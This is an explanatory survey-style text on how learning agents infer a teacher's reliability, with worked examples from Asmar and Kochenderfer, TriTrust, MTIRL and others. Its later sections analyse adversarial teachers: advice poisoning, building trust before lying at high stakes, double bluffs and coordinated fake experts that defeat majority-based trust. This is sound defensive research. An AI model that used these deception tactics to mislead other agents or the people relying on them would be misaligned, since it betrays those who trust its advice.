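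A learner in this position can keep a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Researchers call such a task a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. After taking action a and making observation o, the learner updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | a, s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all earlier states s predicts where the opponent may have gone. The first factor then corrects the prediction. For example, if the learner sees nobody in its own square, that square's probability drops to zero. A planning program computes the best action for each belief in advance.

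A learner can treat a recommendation as another observation. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who knows another aircraft is to the left when a controller suggests turning left. The pilot considers what would make that turn sensible, such as high ground ahead, and judges that possibility more likely than before. Similarly, in Tag, a recommendation to go west makes it more likely that the opponent is in the west.

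A learner that treats advice as evidence also gets more use from each recommendation. In experiments from 2022, a robot searched for valuable rocks with help from a teacher that knew which rocks were good. A robot that simply obeyed was overruled about 15 times per round and scored 28.5. One that used the advice to update its belief received about 8 recommendations per round that conflicted with its own choice, and scored 27.5. It had fewer conflicts because what it inferred from one recommendation also improved its later choices.

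### A teacher that makes mostly cheap mistakes

To learn from a recommendation, the learner needs to know how probable it was in each state. Asmar and Kochenderfer use the *noisy-rational* model, which is common in robotics. The probability of recommending action σ in state s is

P(σ | s, λ) = exp(λ Q(s, σ)) / Σ exp(λ Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over all actions a. The *rationality coefficient* λ measures how strongly the teacher favours better actions. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 5, 4 and 3. A teacher with λ = 0 recommends each a third of the time. With λ = 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and with λ = 5 the teacher names the best action more than 99% of the time.

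The beta model gives a teacher the same chance of error everywhere, whereas a noisy-rational teacher errs often when two actions are almost equally good and seldom when one is much better. The effect of the noisy-rational model's coefficient, λ, depends on the units of reward, because the chance of error is determined by λ multiplied by the difference in Q-values. With Q-values of −130 and −138, a teacher with λ = 1 would pick the better action 99.97% of the time. The same λ can therefore describe a mediocre teacher in one task and a nearly perfect one in another.

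The learner doesn't know λ, so it keeps a probability for each of a few possible values. Suppose it considers 0, 1 and 5 equally likely. The table shows its belief after a single recommendation.

| Recommended action | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best (Q = 5) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Second-best (Q = 4) | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Worst (Q = 3) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.0001 |

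For the second row, the learner multiplies each prior probability of 1/3 by the probability that that type of teacher would name the best action (0.33, 0.67 or 0.99), then divides each product by the sum of all three. Good advice raises trust slowly, since even a random teacher gives it a third of the time. One second-best recommendation almost rules out an excellent teacher. In a state where all actions have the same Q-value, a recommendation provides no evidence about the teacher, so the learner's trust does not change.

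### Two unknowns at once

In Tag, the learner is unsure about both the opponent's position and the teacher's reliability. It therefore keeps a joint belief over every combination of state and coefficient:

b′(s′, λ′) ∝ P(o | a, s′) P(σ | s′, λ′) Σ P(s′, λ′ | s, λ, a) b(s, λ)

A simplified case shows what the combination adds. Suppose the opponent is standing still, either in the east (probability 0.8) or in the west (0.2). The teacher is equally likely to be guessing or informed, and an informed teacher names the right direction 90% of the time. The teacher recommends west.

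| Case | Before | Chance of hearing "west" | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, guessing | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| East, informed | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| West, guessing | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| West, informed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

The probability that the opponent is in the west rises from 0.20 to 0.37, while the probability that the teacher is informed falls from 0.50 to 0.34. The learner has moved towards the teacher's view while trusting the teacher less. Its trust rises to 0.64 if it later finds the opponent in the west, and falls to 0.17 if it finds the opponent in the east. The joint belief lets the learner reassess old advice when it discovers the facts, even if it never acted on that advice.

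The update assumes that the teacher's errors are independent of the learner's own observations, and that each recommendation depends only on the current state. Allowing five possible coefficients also makes planning harder, because it multiplies the number of hidden combinations by five. Asmar and Kochenderfer limit the extra computation by separating what the learner can see, such as its own position, from what it must infer.

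### Keeping the belief from hardening

If the learner assumes that λ never changes, a long run of good advice can make it almost certain of its teacher. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore let the coefficient switch with a small probability t at every step, with all other values equally likely. With m possible values, each probability changes between recommendations as follows:

b′(λ) = (1 − t) b(λ) + t (1 − b(λ)) / (m − 1)

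In the example with Q-values of 5, 4 and 3, suppose the teacher names the best action ten times in a row and then the second-best.

| Assumed chance of change per step | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

If the teacher has become random, the learner that rules out change would need about 22 random recommendations, on average, before it considered λ = 0 as likely as λ = 1. The learner that allows for change gives that possibility substantial weight at once. ElSalamouny and colleagues preferred this kind of explicit model of change to a forgetting factor.

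The chance of change t, like a forgetting factor, is hard to choose and makes the learner discard sound evidence when the teacher stays the same. With five possible coefficients and t = 0.05, even a belief that starts out certain becomes close to uniform after 33 steps without advice. With t = 0.01, this would take about 165 steps. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest tying changes to identifiable events, such as a new operator.

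Robots already use similar beliefs to predict how people will move. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a small drone estimated the coefficient of a person walking through a room. Considering about ten possible values was enough for a large improvement over using a fixed one. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tracks each person's coefficient and destination together, and produces predictions 125 times a second for a robot moving among several people.

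### Does learned trust help?

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested their method in Tag and RockSample. In RockSample, a robot knows where the rocks are but not which are good. It can check them with a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. It earns 10 points for sampling a good rock or leaving the area, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. The learner considered coefficients of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and received free advice at every step. The table gives the average score per round for Tag and for a 7-by-7 RockSample grid with eight rocks.

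| What the learner does | Tag, λ = 1 | Tag, λ = 2 | Tag, λ = 5 | Rocks, λ = 1 | Rocks, λ = 2 | Rocks, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Always obeys | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 21.1 | 27.6 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 | −5.7 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 25.6 | 26.9 |
| Assumes λ = 2 | −8.3 | −4.9 | −3.1 | 21.8 | 26.3 | 27.7 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 27.9 |
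| Learns λ | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 26.3 | 27.8 |

With a weak teacher (λ = 1) in Tag, obeying the advice was worse than ignoring it, but the learner that inferred the coefficient gained 2.7 points from the same advice. With a strong teacher (λ = 5), it scored within half a point of the −2.3 achieved by a player that could always see the opponent. Throughout, it did about as well as a learner that knew the true coefficient. Matching that learner was easier than it would be in practice, because the true value was always among those the learner considered and the teachers followed the assumed model exactly.

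Most of the benefit came from treating advice as evidence. With the weak teacher in RockSample, learning λ scored 11.2 points more than obeying, but only 1.8 more than fixing λ at 2. In the other five columns, fixing λ at 2 came within 0.3 points of learning it. A designer with a reasonable guess at the teacher's quality may therefore gain little from the extra computation needed to learn λ, as long as the teacher stays the same.

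Overestimating a teacher's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. In RockSample, a learner that assumed a coefficient of 5 when the truth was 1 lost 8.6 points and did worse than with no advice. With the opposite mistake, it lost only 1 point. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry when inferring a person's goals from their choices. If the person never errs, the true goal remains among the best explanations whatever coefficient the learner assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises, so an overtrusting learner infers the wrong goal to explain the mistake. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that slight underestimation appears safer.

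The case for learning λ is stronger when the teacher changes. In further Tag experiments, Asmar and Kochenderfer switched the teacher's coefficient at set intervals. A learner that always assumed λ = 5 did well while the true value was 2 or more and badly when it fell to 0 or 1. Both learners that inferred λ handled the changes better. After the teacher got worse, the learner that allowed a 5% chance of change per step soon returned to nearly the best possible performance, while the one that assumed a constant teacher scored poorly for longer. In the earlier experiments with unchanging teachers, allowing for change lowered the score by at most 0.3 points, so it is a low-risk precaution when advice is free and arrives at every step.

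### What is an answer worth?

So far the teacher has spoken at every step, but often the learner must ask, and each question has a price. The *value of information*, an idea from decision theory in the 1960s, compares the best the learner can expect after an answer with the best it can expect now:

value of asking = Σ P(answer) × (best expected reward after that answer) − (best expected reward now)

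The learner should ask if this value exceeds the price. Suppose the right direction at a fork earns 10 points and the wrong one nothing. The learner gives east a probability of 0.6, so acting now is worth 6 points. A teacher is right 80% of the time. The learner works through both possible answers:

1. It expects to hear "east" with probability 0.56. East is then right with probability 0.86, so going east is worth 8.6 points.
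2. It expects to hear "west" with probability 0.44. West is then right with probability 0.73, so going west is worth 7.3 points.
3. The weighted average is 8 points, so asking is worth 2.

Asking is useful only if the answer could change what the learner does. If the learner had started with a probability of 0.9 for east, it would go east after either answer, so asking would be worth nothing.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language-model assistants that receive ambiguous requests. The assistant lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how well it could act after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting immediately outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks,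 it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a finished answer, asking first often brought no benefit. Asking would be more worthwhile if a mistake could not be corrected.

Their calculation covers only the next question, so it can make a learner too reluctant to try an unknown teacher. At the fork, suppose the teacher is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or to be guessing. An answer is right 65% of the time, which makes it worth 0.5 points. Asking deducts 1 point, so the learner should not ask if this is its only fork. But if a hundred similar forks lie ahead and the learner discovers each time which way was right, a dozen or so questions would usually reveal which kind of teacher it has. If the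 teacher is right 80% of the time, asking would then bring an average net gain of 1 point at every remaining fork.

A full POMDP plan includes this benefit because the teacher's reliability is part of the hidden state. The value of asking in belief b, when the answer σ leads to belief b_σ, is

Q(b, ask) = −price + γ Σ P(σ | b) V(b_σ)

Here V is the value of acting as well as possible from then on, which includes asking again if that helps. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, explain that exact planning is usually impossible because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five actions and five observations, ten steps already give about 95 trillion histories. Their planner reduces computation by ignoring observations where they have little value. Asmar and Kochenderfer use SARSOP, an existing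 planner that works with a sample of beliefs. They first solve the task without the option to ask, which gives the Q-values for the teacher model, then add that option and solve it again.

### Paying to find out

When the learner received advice only on request, a weak teacher in Tag was no longer worth consulting. Asking takes a turn, during which the opponent can move. The table shows averages over simulations of 15 rounds each, with no limit on questions. Without advice, the learner scored −10.8.

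| Teacher's true λ | Score, constant teacher assumed | Questions per round | Score, 5% chance of change assumed | Questions per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.3 | 0.3 | −12.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 | −11.0 | 5.3 | −11.1 | 6.4 |
| 2 | −9.1 | 4.5 | −9.2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | −7.4 | 3.2 | −7.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | −7.1 | 3.0 | −7.2 | 2.8 |

The learner that assumed a constant teacher quickly gave up on a random one. The learner that allowed for change kept asking to check whether the teacher had improved, and it scored almost 2 points per round less than if it had never asked. Allowing for change was a safeguard with little downside when advice was free, but it lowers the score substantially when each check carries a penalty.

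When the learner could ask only once per round, advice helped only modestly, and when the teacher got worse, the learner scored lower than it did without advice. A round lasted about 32 steps, almost exactly the time a 5% chance of change takes to erase the learner's belief about the teacher. The learner therefore began each round with little memory of the previous answer.

In the version of RockSample with an 8-by-8 grid and four rocks, each question reduced the score by 1 point, and the learners that inferred λ never asked. Asmar and Kochenderfer regard this as rational, because the expected benefit was too small unless the learner started with a strong belief that the teacher was good. But these learners never asked even when the true λ was 10, while a learner that assumed λ = 5 did ask such a teacher and scored 11.8 instead of 10.2. This is selective feedback again, because only an answer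 could have raised the inferring learners' trust. Including reliability in the hidden state solves the problem when advice arrives unasked, but not when the learner's starting belief makes the first question seem not worth the penalty.

*Active teacher selection for reward learning* uses a similar plan for a harder problem, in which the learner never sees its rewards and must ask teachers which of two items is better. In simulated paper recommendation, a planner that decided when and whom to ask earned more reward than methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. The less accurate teacher is sometimes the better one to ask, because a perfect teacher always prefers the better item and so reveals only the order. A teacher with a coefficient of 0.5 prefers an item worth 3 points more about 82% of the time and one worth 1 point more about 62% of the time, so its repeated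 answers also reveal the size of the difference. In a simulated vaccine trial, however, a strategy that never paid for a test earned slightly more reward on average than the planner, though it failed to identify the best vaccine.

### Where would the Q-values come from?

The method depends on Q-values that the planner computes in advance from a complete model of the task. A learner that starts from scratch has neither, and that is when it most needs advice. As in peer learning, good and bad advice look alike while all its Q-values are equal, so its trust doesn't change. If it wrongly ranks the three actions 3, 4 and 5, an excellent teacher will look worse than random, and the learner will settle on λ = 0.

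Unknown rewards make the coefficient harder to infer, because behaviour in such models depends only on the product of the coefficient and the Q-values, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out. A teacher with λ = 1 and Q-values of 5, 4 and 3 behaves exactly like one with λ = 0.1 and Q-values of 50, 40 and 30. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating the coefficient requires a calibration task with known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues used four such tasks, with five pieces of feedback on each. The ambiguity should fade with experience if the learner receives its own rewards. Such a learner could also calibrate a teacher by asking for advice in states it already knows well, provided the teacher is about as good elsewhere.

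*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) shows that a learner can estimate teachers' reliability and its own Q-values together. It extends Advise, an algorithm that multiplies a teacher's "right" and "wrong" labels with the learner's own policy, by estimating how often each teacher's labels are correct. The estimates combine the labels with the learner's current Q-values and give more weight to states where those values have moved further from zero, a rough sign that the learner knows something there. In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated teachers, whose labels were correct between 20% and 90% of the time, all the estimates converged to the true values, and the learner improved faster than one without feedback.

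*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) adds a rule for asking: after each episode, the learner requests labels only for the actions whose quality is most uncertain. In preliminary tests, this sped up learning in most tasks and outperformed the alternatives in a simulation of blood-glucose control. But a rule based on uncertainty alone can waste questions on choices that have little effect on the outcome.

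Even a complete plan may leave something out, and then a low coefficient can be misleading. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about. The detour looks irrational, so the estimated coefficient falls. They interpret this as a sign that the robot's model fits badly, and the robot responds by predicting a wider range of movements. A learner taking advice would respond by trusting its teacher less. It may dismiss a teacher's advice to take a detour because its own model doesn't include the hazard. The pilot could infer high ground from the controller's suggestion only because the pilot had considered that possibility.

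The method can tolerate some departures from the teacher model. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested a teacher in Tag that gave honest but incomplete hints. It followed a simple rule, naming a direction only when the opponent was near certain walls and the learner was not. The learner that allowed for change scored −7.4, compared with −10.8 without advice.

The coefficient cannot go below zero, so the learner can at best model a teacher that always recommends the worst action on purpose as one that guesses. It would come to ignore this teacher, although reversing the advice would be more useful. Yamagata and colleagues' method can in effect reverse it, because a teacher whose labels are correct 20% of the time is as informative as one whose labels are correct 80% of the time. But that works only if the teacher is consistently wrong. A teacher that earns a high coefficient with honest advice and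 then lies can also distort the learner's belief about the world. For example, it can convince the learner that the opponent is to the west by sending it there. Asmar and Kochenderfer conceded in 2022 that treating advice as evidence is "not resilient to bad actors".

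## What if the teacher lies or wants something else?

A noisy teacher makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the learner, whereas a strategic teacher chooses its bad advice for the effect it will have. Suppose a wrong action wastes 2 steps in 95 of 100 states and 40 steps in the other five. Two teachers each give bad advice in five states, so both have a success rate of 95%. If one errs at random, the learner loses about 20 steps on average. If the other picks the five states where a wrong action wastes 40 steps, the learner loses 200.

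Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over many recommendations or several teachers, which is why counting and voting work. Lies may not, because a liar can repeat the same lie, coordinate with other liars, or adapt to how the learner measures trust.

### Advice that costs nothing at first

Cheng and Li (2021), in *Poisoning Attack for Inter-agent Transfer Learning*, studied a learner that asks a single teacher for advice. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the most damaging advice. They tested three rules for when the learner asks, and the attacker could significantly affect the learner's performance under all three.

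Derstroff and colleagues describe this kind of adversary as one that minimises the learner's long-term reward without changing its immediate reward. A simple version would work as follows:

1. The attacker finds the best action in the learner's state and the immediate reward for it.
2. It lists the other actions that earn the same immediate reward.
3. It recommends the one with the lowest Q-value.

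In Mountain Car, every step earns −1, so the attacker can recommend almost any action without lowering the immediate reward. If the learner counts advice as good whenever the immediate reward is no worse than usual, 100 harmful recommendations will raise its trust in the attacker from 0.5 to 0.99. The attacker has fewer options in a task where mistakes lower the reward immediately.

As the peer-learning experiments showed, a learner can detect such an attack if its trust also reflects the value of the next state. This requires reasonable Q-values, which the attacker can stop the learner from acquiring. Q-learning corrects the value of each action the learner takes, so bad advice does not directly falsify the estimates. But a car that obeys the attacker at every step never reaches the top of the hill, so it never learns that some states are closer to the goal than others. The attack therefore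 works best on a beginner. A learner that sometimes acts on its own has some protection, because it can discover the goal without the teacher.

### Betrayal after earned trust

A more patient liar gives good advice while little is at stake and lies when a lie will do serious damage. Suppose a teacher gives 100 good recommendations and then only bad ones. The table shows the learner's trust under the beta model with different forgetting factors (λ), where λ = 1 means the learner forgets nothing.

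| λ | After 100 good | After 1 bad | After 5 bad | After 10 bad | Bad recommendations until trust is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 101 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 7 |

If the learner doesn't gradually forget old evidence, a teacher with a longer good record can tell more lies before the learner stops listening. A forgetting factor of 0.9 cuts the number of lies from 101 to 7.

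But a learner that forgets quickly also regains trust quickly after a lie. Suppose the teacher lies once in every 20 recommendations. With λ = 0.9, trust falls to 0.82 after each lie and climbs back to 0.90 before the next, so the learner never stops following the teacher. If each good recommendation saves one step and each lie adds 100, the learner loses a net 81 steps in every cycle. It can defend itself by weighting each outcome by what was at stake, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested for market deals. Without forgetting, the totals after one cycle are 19 good and 100 bad, and trust is 0.17.

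Neither forgetting nor weighting protects the learner from a teacher's first lie. Suppose 5% of teachers give good advice when the stakes are low but lie when they are high, and the rest are always honest and competent. After 100 good recommendations in low-stakes states, there is still a 5% chance that the teacher is a liar, because both kinds of teacher would have the same record. Under the beta model, which treats the teacher's behavior as the same in every state, the chance of bad advice is only 1%. With a 5% chance of a lie, the learner should follow the advice in a high-stakes state only if the possible loss is less than 19 times the possible gain.

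A separate trust record for high-stakes states would limit the damage, because trust in those states would start at 0.5 no matter how well the teacher had done elsewhere. But the learner would also reject a lot of honest advice in the states where advice would help most.

### A false belief about the world

A misleading expert can also damage what a learner believes about its environment. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, consider a learner and an expert that face the same multi-armed bandit. The learner sees the expert's results but not its actions. It has a list of possible worlds, each of which specifies what every action would pay. If it fully trusts the expert, it assumes that every result came from the best action, and updates its belief in each world θ accordingly:

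P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) Π p(result | θ, best action in θ)

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and two actions, each of which wins or loses:

| | Left wins | Right wins |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 80% | 50% |
| World 2 | 20% | 50% |

The learner is in World 1, where left is best, but the expert always plays right. After 20 rounds, the learner has seen the expert win 10 times and lose 10 times. The learner assumes that the expert plays the best action, which would win 80% of the time in World 1 and 50% in World 2, so it is now 99% sure that it is in World 2. It therefore plays right and wins 50% of the time instead of 80%. It cannot discover its error by playing right, because right wins equally often in both worlds.

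Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a learner still finds the true world, though more slowly, if the expert makes only occasional mistakes. If enough of the expert's results come from an adversary, the learner ends up "confidently wrong", and its losses keep growing in proportion to time. In simulations, an expert that never played the best action and chose randomly among the others did not help the learner. An expert that usually supplied results from a false world made the learner do worse than with no expert.

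Their remedy is to infer how the expert behaves along with what the world is like. The learner considers different policies π that the expert might follow, and calculates how likely each result is under each combination of world and policy:

P(result | θ, π) = Σ π(a) p(result | θ, a)

In the example, suppose the learner starts out thinking that the expert is equally likely to play any mix of left and right. Ten wins in 20 rounds then fit both worlds equally well, since the expert may be playing right most of the time. The learner's belief stays at 50% for each world. The learner keeps trying both actions and finds out which world it is in after a few rounds of playing left.

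Modelling the expert can therefore prevent unjustified certainty in the learner. At every step, the learner also estimates whether its own result or the expert's is likely to be more informative about which action is best, and learns from that one. A learner that ignores a good expert can do much worse. In a test where the best action always gave the same distinctive result, a learner that chose its source this way had 99% less regret after 500 steps than one that learned alone.

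Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the remedy with 500 possible worlds, 20 actions and an expert that took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. When the expert's results could distinguish the worlds, the fully trusting learner kept losing reward, while the learner that modelled the expert detected the problem and relied on its own experience.

That expert was noisy but not dishonest. The remedy assumes that the expert's policy never changes, so it does not cover a teacher that later turns against the learner. It also assumes that the expert cannot invent results, so it does not cover the paper's simulated adversary, which supplied results from a false world.

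### Reversing a consistent liar

Instead of ignoring a teacher that always lies, a learner can reverse its advice. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* presents a method for this, called TriTrust. Several experts each compare pairs of recordings of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. From these preferences, the method learns a reward function R and a trust value α for each expert. The probability that an expert prefers recording i to recording j is

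P = σ(α ΔR), where ΔR = R(i) − R(j) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This resembles the noisy-rational model, except that α can be negative. If one recording is 2 points better than the other, an expert with α = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 prefers it 12% of the time.

TriTrust adjusts R and α together to minimise the loss

L = −Σ [ y log σ(α ΔR) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(α ΔR)) ]

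Here y is 1 if the expert preferred i and 0 if it preferred j. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the expert's choice. For example, if an expert prefers a recording that is worse by 2 points, the loss is 2.13 with α = 1, 0.69 with α = 0, and 0.13 with α = −1. An expert that keeps preferring worse recordings ends up with a negative α, so its preferences count in reverse. TriTrust also rescales the trust values to lie between −1 and 1 and reduces the influence of experts whose trust is near zero.

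If every reward and every trust value changes sign, α ΔR and therefore the loss stay the same, but the agent learns to do the opposite of what it should. To avoid this, TriTrust starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every expert, so that the first step is in effect a vote. This works only if reliable experts outnumber liars, which the paper calls the *reliable-majority condition*.

In simulations with three reliable experts and one liar, TriTrust found the right sign in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs when the rewards started at large random values. With one reliable expert and three liars, it never found the right sign. In tests with ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered liars, and about half the time when they were equal in number.

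Agents trained on the rewards TriTrust learned also did well. When one of four experts always lied, a simulated robot that had to sweep an object into a hole succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true rewards. The best competing method succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust. In a running task, TriTrust scored about 800 points and the best competing method scored 570. The competing methods filter out individual bad labels and were not designed to handle such an expert.

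With five experts and only 500 comparisons, a liar was even more useful than an expert that guessed. In a walking task, the agent scored 263 with two reliable experts and three guessers, and 533 when a liar replaced one of the guessers. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

These liars followed fixed rules. A liar that knew about the reversal would have several options:

- *It could mix lies with truth.* In simulations where the adversary lied at random a quarter or half of the time, its trust ended up near zero or slightly positive. TriTrust then mostly ignored it instead of reversing it.
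- *It could lie only when it matters.* The push on an expert's trust, starting from zero, is proportional to the gap in estimated reward. If an expert is truthful about 96 pairs with a gap of 0.1 and lies about four pairs with a gap of 2, the truthful answers outweigh the lies by 9.6 to 8. Its trust stays slightly positive, so its lies count as sincere. A fifth lie would tip the balance, which makes TriTrust harder to fool this way than a plain count of successes.
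- *It could bluff twice.* An expert that lies about unimportant pairs until its trust is strongly negative can then answer truthfully about important ones, and TriTrust will reverse the truth until it has adjusted.
- *It could bring in more liars.* If one person can pose as several experts, the reliable majority may disappear.

The double bluff works because TriTrust, like the beta model, assumes a teacher will keep behaving as it has. Ignoring a liar's advice helps the learner less than reversing it, but gives the liar less control over the learner.

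### Judging teachers by agreement

TriTrust depends on a majority only at the start, whereas *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022), an earlier system from the University of Southampton, depends on one throughout. It trains an agent without any reward from the environment. Several trainers say whether each of the agent's actions was the best one, and their combined verdict serves as the reward. The system has no independent way to check that verdict, so it rates each trainer by how often it agrees with the others.

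The system keeps a record of good and bad outcomes for each trainer and calculates trust with subjective logic. Suppose trainer A, with a trust of 0.8, approves an action, while trainers B and C, each with a trust of 0.6, reject it. The system combines their answers as follows:

1. It multiplies the probabilities of the answers. If the action is right, they have a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072. The action is therefore right with a probability of 64%.
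2. It takes a vote weighted by trust. The action gets 0.8 out of 2.0, or 40%.
3. It averages the two results, giving the vote more weight when the trust values are uncertain. With an average uncertainty of 0.2, the result is 59%, so the system rewards the action.
4. It updates the trainers' records by the margin between the two verdicts, which is 0.18. A gains 0.18 of a good outcome, and B and C each gain 0.18 of a bad one.

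When the agent repeats an action, the system may request another verdict on it, and is more likely to do so if the earlier verdict was close.

In one experiment, 50 simulated trainers each answered about a tenth of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The combined method was almost always the most accurate, and it beat voting by the most when trainers differed widely in reliability. Plain voting was slightly better when the trainers were all equally reliable and each was right less than 75% of the time. In a grid with cliffs, an agent with five trainers whose average reliability was 0.7 got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with around 70% for an agent with one trainer.

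The system assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. If three of five trainers always give the same wrong answer, they win the first vote by 60% to 40%. The system's trust in them then rises to 0.55, its trust in the two honest trainers falls to 0.45, and the gap grows with every question.

A group of patient liars would be even harder to detect. Suppose five trainers have each earned a trust of 0.9 by answering honestly, and three of them then agree on a lie about one important action. From the multiplication in the first step, the system calculates a 90% probability that the lie is true, and it lowers its trust in the two trainers who were right. Outside evidence helps but is no guarantee, as TRAVOS's poor results with only lying sources showed.

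### Learning whom to ignore

Instead of calculating trust by a formula, agents can learn whom to trust by trial and error. Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, placed 16 agents in a 4-by-4 grid and trained them to agree on a value of 1. Each reliable agent started with the right value with a probability between 70% and 100%. Unreliable agents always sent 0. In each of 30 steps, a reliable agent did the following:

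1. It collected the values of the neighbours it trusted.
2. It adopted one at random from these values and its own.
3. It could start or stop trusting one neighbour.

An agent received a reward of +1 if it and all its neighbours held the right value, and −1 otherwise. The agents trained with Q-learning for 20,000 episodes, and the researchers then tested them for 2,000 more. They repeated each experiment with 30 random arrangements and varied the share of reliable agents from 25% to 100%.

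The trust mechanism significantly increased the share of reliable agents that held the right value, compared with trusting everyone. It also helped when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random, and performance stayed similar in grids of up to 100 agents. But the agents often failed to identify their reliable neighbours and trusted too few of them, and trust was seldom mutual. Since their own starting values were usually right, they risked little by ignoring others.

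The reward may partly cause these errors. Under Fung and colleagues' definition, an agent next to an unreliable neighbour receives −1 rather than +1 whatever it does, because that neighbour always holds 0. The agent therefore can't learn from its reward to distrust that neighbour.

These agents' reward depended on the true value, which gave them a check that the Southampton system lacks. However, they chose whom to trust without considering what their neighbours had just sent. They learned a fixed opinion of each neighbour over thousands of episodes, so after training they could not have noticed if a reliable neighbour started to lie.

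### Honest advice for another goal

A teacher can be honest and competent and still give the learner bad advice, because it wants something else. Suppose the learner in Mountain Car wants to reach the top in as few steps as possible, while the teacher also wants to save fuel and counts each acceleration as one extra point of cost. They compare two routes:

| Route | Steps | Accelerations | Cost to learner | Cost to teacher |
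|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 150 | 140 | 150 | 290 |
| Economical | 180 | 60 | 180 | 240 |

The teacher sincerely recommends the economical route, which takes the learner 30 steps. A learner that fully trusts the teacher's results can be misled as badly by this teacher as by a liar. In the example with two worlds, the learner would reach the same false conclusion whether the expert always played right to deceive it or because the expert had its own reasons to prefer right.

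Standard trust models misrepresent a teacher that lies or has different goals. The beta model records a moderate success rate. The noisy-rational model treats the bad advice as random error and lowers its estimate of the teacher's rationality, even though the teacher is perfectly rational given its own goals.

Reversing the advice doesn't help either. Reversing advice meant to save fuel would waste fuel without getting the car to the top any faster. The learner and teacher also agree on many choices, such as preferring a route that is both shorter and more economical, and reversal would make this good advice bad. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* warns that negative trust makes sense only if the experts share an objective. Where people legitimately hold different values, reversing a dissenting minority's preferences could override valid views.

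The learner would do better to estimate what the teacher wants. Suppose it knows that the teacher cares about fuel but not how much. If each acceleration adds c points, the teacher prefers the economical route when

180 + 60c < 150 + 140c

which means that c is greater than 0.375. A single preference thus tells the learner something about the teacher's goal, and further preferences can narrow the range. The learner can then follow the teacher where fuel makes no difference and discount its advice to coast. The method of Jarne Ornia and colleagues needs even less information, because it estimates what the expert tends to do without assuming a motive.

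An honest teacher is easier to model than a strategic one because its goal doesn't depend on how much the learner trusts it. The learner can also ask the teacher about its goal, although a liar could answer falsely. But if the learner never considers that a driver might care about fuel, for example, it will probably mistake a good driver with that goal for a bad one.

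## How well do language-model agents judge the advice of other agents?

When language models work in groups, one model can get advice from the others on a question it must answer. That model is the learner, the others are its teachers, and the advice is a proposed answer, often with an argument for it. The learner has no Q-values, so it can check the advice only against its own answer. The advice is fluent whether it is right or wrong, so its style is a poor guide to its quality.

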